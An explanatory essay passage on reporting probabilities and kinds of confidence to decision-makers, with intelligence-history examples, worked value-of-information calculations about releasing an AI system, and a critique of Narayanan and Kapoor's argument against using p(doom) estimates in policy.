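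Analysts can think a claim is almost certainly true and still report it with low confidence. In 2007 US intelligence analysts were almost certain that a building at al-Kibar in Syria was part of a nuclear weapons programme, but they couldn't find the rest of the programme. The director of the CIA told President Bush that he could offer the conclusion only with low confidence, and Bush decided not to attack. Waiting carried little risk, because the reactor was years away from producing material for a weapon.

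In 2011 President Obama had to decide whether to raid a compound in Pakistan where Osama bin Laden might be living. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the probability at 95%, and the agency's deputy director put it at 60%. Friedman and Zeckhauser judge that the evidence was weaker than it had been for al-Kibar and that the experts agreed less. Obama still ordered the raid. The agencies had run out of ways to learn more, and bin Laden might leave at any time.

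To see whether officials respond to these distinctions, Friedman and Zeckhauser gave three hypothetical decisions to 223 national security professionals on a course at the US National War College. In one, analysts put the chance that hostages were inside a certain building at 60% or 75%. The researchers randomly varied whether the analysts had much reliable evidence, whether they disagreed and whether further investigation could change their assessment. Each kind of confidence affected the answers separately from the probability. The table shows how strongly participants favoured gathering more information, on a scale from 1 to 7.

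| | Analysts disagree | Analysts largely agree |
|---|---|---|
| More study could change the assessment | 5.32 | 5.19 |
| More study would not change it much | 5.01 | 4.31 |

Participants were, reasonably, most inclined to wait when they would learn something by waiting. But even when they would learn nothing, disagreement among the analysts made them more reluctant to act. Friedman and Zeckhauser consider this a sensible second step. It can be, if the official uses the time to ask why the analysts disagree, as Obama did. Otherwise, the official loses time and still has the same estimate. This could easily happen with AI, because experts disagree widely about the risk of extinction and much of their disagreement may not shrink soon.

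In a second experiment, 1,000 people recruited online gave probabilities for political events and rated each of the three kinds of confidence on a five-point scale. They gave all three the same rating only 17% of the time, and a quarter of the time two of the ratings were at least three points apart. The participants had no special training, so expert advisers should be able to report the three separately. Neither experiment shows how much difference reporting them separately would make in a real crisis, where officials are under many other pressures.

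### Two beliefs with the same average

How much new information would change a probability can affect what someone should do, even when the current probability is the same. Suppose a company has to decide whether to release an AI system. Release would bring 8 units of benefit, and a catastrophe would do 100 units of harm. Two advisers, Lena and Raj, both put the probability of catastrophe at 5%.

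Lena thinks the danger lies in how the public would use the system, so no laboratory test would change her 5%. Raj thinks there is a 90% chance that the system is well behaved, with a 1% risk of catastrophe, and a 10% chance that it has a hidden fault, with a 41% risk. His average is also 5%:

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 41% = 5%

The company could run a test that shows whether the system has the fault. The delay would cost 1 unit.

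| Choice | Expected result for Lena | Expected result for Raj |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 8 − 5 = 3 | 8 − 5 = 3 |
| Cancel | 0 | 0 |
| Test, then decide | 3 − 1 = 2 | 0.9 × (8 − 1) − 1 = 5.3 |

If the test were impossible, both advisers should recommend release. With the test available, Lena should still recommend releasing the system now, but Raj should recommend waiting. If the test finds the fault, the company cancels the release and avoids an expected loss of 33 units. A company that heard only "5%" from each couldn't know that their advice should differ.

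The value of information is how much better a person expects to do by learning something before choosing. The test is worth 3.3 units to Raj, so he should accept any delay that loses him less than that. A less reliable test that caught 80% of faulty systems and raised a false alarm for 10% of sound ones would be worth about 2 units to him, still enough to justify the delay.

A wide distribution doesn't by itself make waiting worthwhile. If no available test could detect the fault, Raj would be in the same position as Lena, however unsure he was. Waiting is also less valuable if a competitor would release an equally dangerous system in the meantime.

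### Starting from the decision

The test is useful to Raj only because its result could change the company's choice. Release is worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe is below 8%, and the test could put that probability at either 1% or 41%. If the benefit of release were 50 units, the company should release the system even at 41%, so the test would be worth nothing.

An adviser can start with the thresholds at which the official's decision would change, then roughly estimate the range of the risk. More analysis is worthwhile only if that range crosses a threshold. If it does, the adviser breaks the question into parts, studies those that could move the estimate across the threshold, and stops when the likely benefit of further study no longer justifies the effort.

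Suppose an official would require outside audits of AI companies if the risk were above 2% and halt the largest training runs if it were above 20%. Harriet's estimate of 5.7% supports audits but not a halt. Her models also give the estimates she might reach after two more years of news.

| Next two years | Probability | Harriet's estimate afterwards | What the official would do |
|---|---|---|---|
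| Both fast | About 15% | 22.6% | Halt |
| One fast, one slower | About 40% | 4.9% | Audits |
| Both slower | About 46% | 1.0% | Neither |

The official can now draft the rules for a halt in case they are needed, and can give the audit law an expiry date. The table is short enough for a one-page briefing, and anyone who doubts it can ask to see the models. But the table is no more reliable than the likelihoods Harriet invented, so she should also say how the last column would change with other plausible values.

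Setting the thresholds may be harder than estimating the risk. The threshold for a measure depends on its cost, the harm a catastrophe would do and how much of the risk the measure would remove:

threshold = cost / (harm × share of the risk removed)

Officials need an estimate of how much a proposed law would change the risk, as well as an estimate of the total risk. If the law costs 1 unit and the catastrophe would cause 100 units of harm, a law that halves the risk is worthwhile when the risk is above 2%, but one that removes only a tenth of it is worthwhile only above 10%. Someone with a p(doom) of 40% who thinks the law would achieve nothing therefore has less reason to support it than someone at 2% who thinks it would halve the risk.

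An official who is comparing two laws can ask for the probability of catastrophe under each. A commenter on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* thinks p(doom) is entirely useless because, unlike asteroid risk, it can't be estimated for the case where nobody intervenes. AI companies try to make their systems controllable as an ordinary part of building a good product. This is a good objection to asking for "the" probability of catastrophe, but the official can compare the two laws without imagining a world in which nobody works on safety.

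People also disagree about the size of the harm. If it includes every future life that extinction would prevent, the harm is so large that the threshold falls almost to zero, and preventing extinction takes priority over everything else. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance that God exists makes it rational to believe. An official who rejects that priority has to choose and defend a finite figure for the harm.

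### Whether governments should use these figures at all

Narayanan and Kapoor think the probabilities are too poorly founded to use safely in public policy. They don't object to companies and other private decision-makers using them, but they think a government must be able to justify its use of power to the people it restricts. They hold that a liberal state shouldn't limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. For example, a ban on releasing AI models openly would burden everyone who benefits from such models, and those people could fairly ask where the 10% figure came from.

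The government could answer by pointing to similar past events, a trusted theory or the forecaster's record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these is available for extinction by AI. They read participants' explanations in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer. One suggestion was that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting.

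Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor complain that officials don't know what to do with these probabilities. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would want a figure about a thousand times lower before using that word. They think that when experts express vague fears as numbers, policymakers come away with only vague fears.

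Friedman and Zeckhauser offer some support for the argument about justification. In standard decision theory, two estimates of 5% count equally even if one rests on much better evidence. But many people think it wrong for a government to cause harm without concrete grounds, which is why courts exclude hearsay even when it would make a defendant's guilt seem more probable. A government could therefore accept Harriet's 5.7% as the best available estimate and still doubt that it justifies a ban.

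The case for giving up the numbers is weaker. Without them, officials would have to rely on words, which caused problems for Kennedy. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible", but a reader can't tell whether a negligible risk is 1% or one in a million. Governments also face other dangers that have few precedents. Nuclear weapons have been used in only one war, yet leaders had to consider how each step in Ukraine might affect the chance that they would be used again.

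Numbers also make changes in opinion easier to see. On Metaculus, the combined forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 stood at 34% on 15 December 2021, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February. During those weeks, some news outlets were still publishing articles saying there would be no invasion. The invasion began on 24 February. This is good evidence that a probability can be useful without a clear reference class, although extinction forecasts, unlike this one, can't be checked within months.

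Explicit probabilities can also show where a disagreement lies. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of extinction by AI at one in a million, and a worried colleague puts it at 10%. Both say they would become more concerned if an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. If the sceptic gives such an attack a 1% chance, it could raise their estimate to at most one in 10,000 without contradicting their earlier figures. If the colleague gives it an 80% chance, it could raise theirs to at most 12.5%. An official can see from these figures that the two estimates would remain far apart after an attack, and that the two people also disagree about how likely one is in the next few years.

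Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasters to explain their evidence and method. They praise the 2022 tournament for its openness and think officials should ignore surveys that report only aggregate figures.

Another reader of the essay objects that unreliability "cuts both ways". Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk, which is itself a claim about how a policy would change the probability of catastrophe. If nobody can estimate that probability well enough to justify restrictions, it is hard to see how anyone could be confident that restrictions would raise it.

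They treat the two sides differently because, they argue, people who want to restrict others' freedom carry the burden of proof. Those people must therefore defend their high estimates, while people who oppose restrictions need not defend low ones. This is a reasonable rule about who must argue first, but it doesn't reduce the risk, and an official who follows it may still leave people exposed to a serious danger.

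The same reader accepts that policies should suit a wide range of estimates, but asks why they must be helpful if the risk is negligible but need not be if it is high. The difference matters for measures that work like insurance. Suppose AI development brings 8 units of benefit, a catastrophe would do 100 units of harm, and audits would reduce the benefit by 1 unit and halve the risk of catastrophe.

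| Policy | If the risk is 0.1% | If the risk is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 7.9 | −12 |
| Audits | 6.95 | −3 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 |

Audits aren't the best policy in either column. Compared with no restrictions, they lose about 1 unit if the risk is low and save 9 if it is high. Audits would fail the test that Narayanan and Kapoor propose, because they do no good when the risk is negligible. On these numbers, they are better than no restrictions at any probability above 2%. A government that wanted to require audits would have to persuade the public that the risk might well exceed 2%, which is easier than defending a figure of 5.7%.
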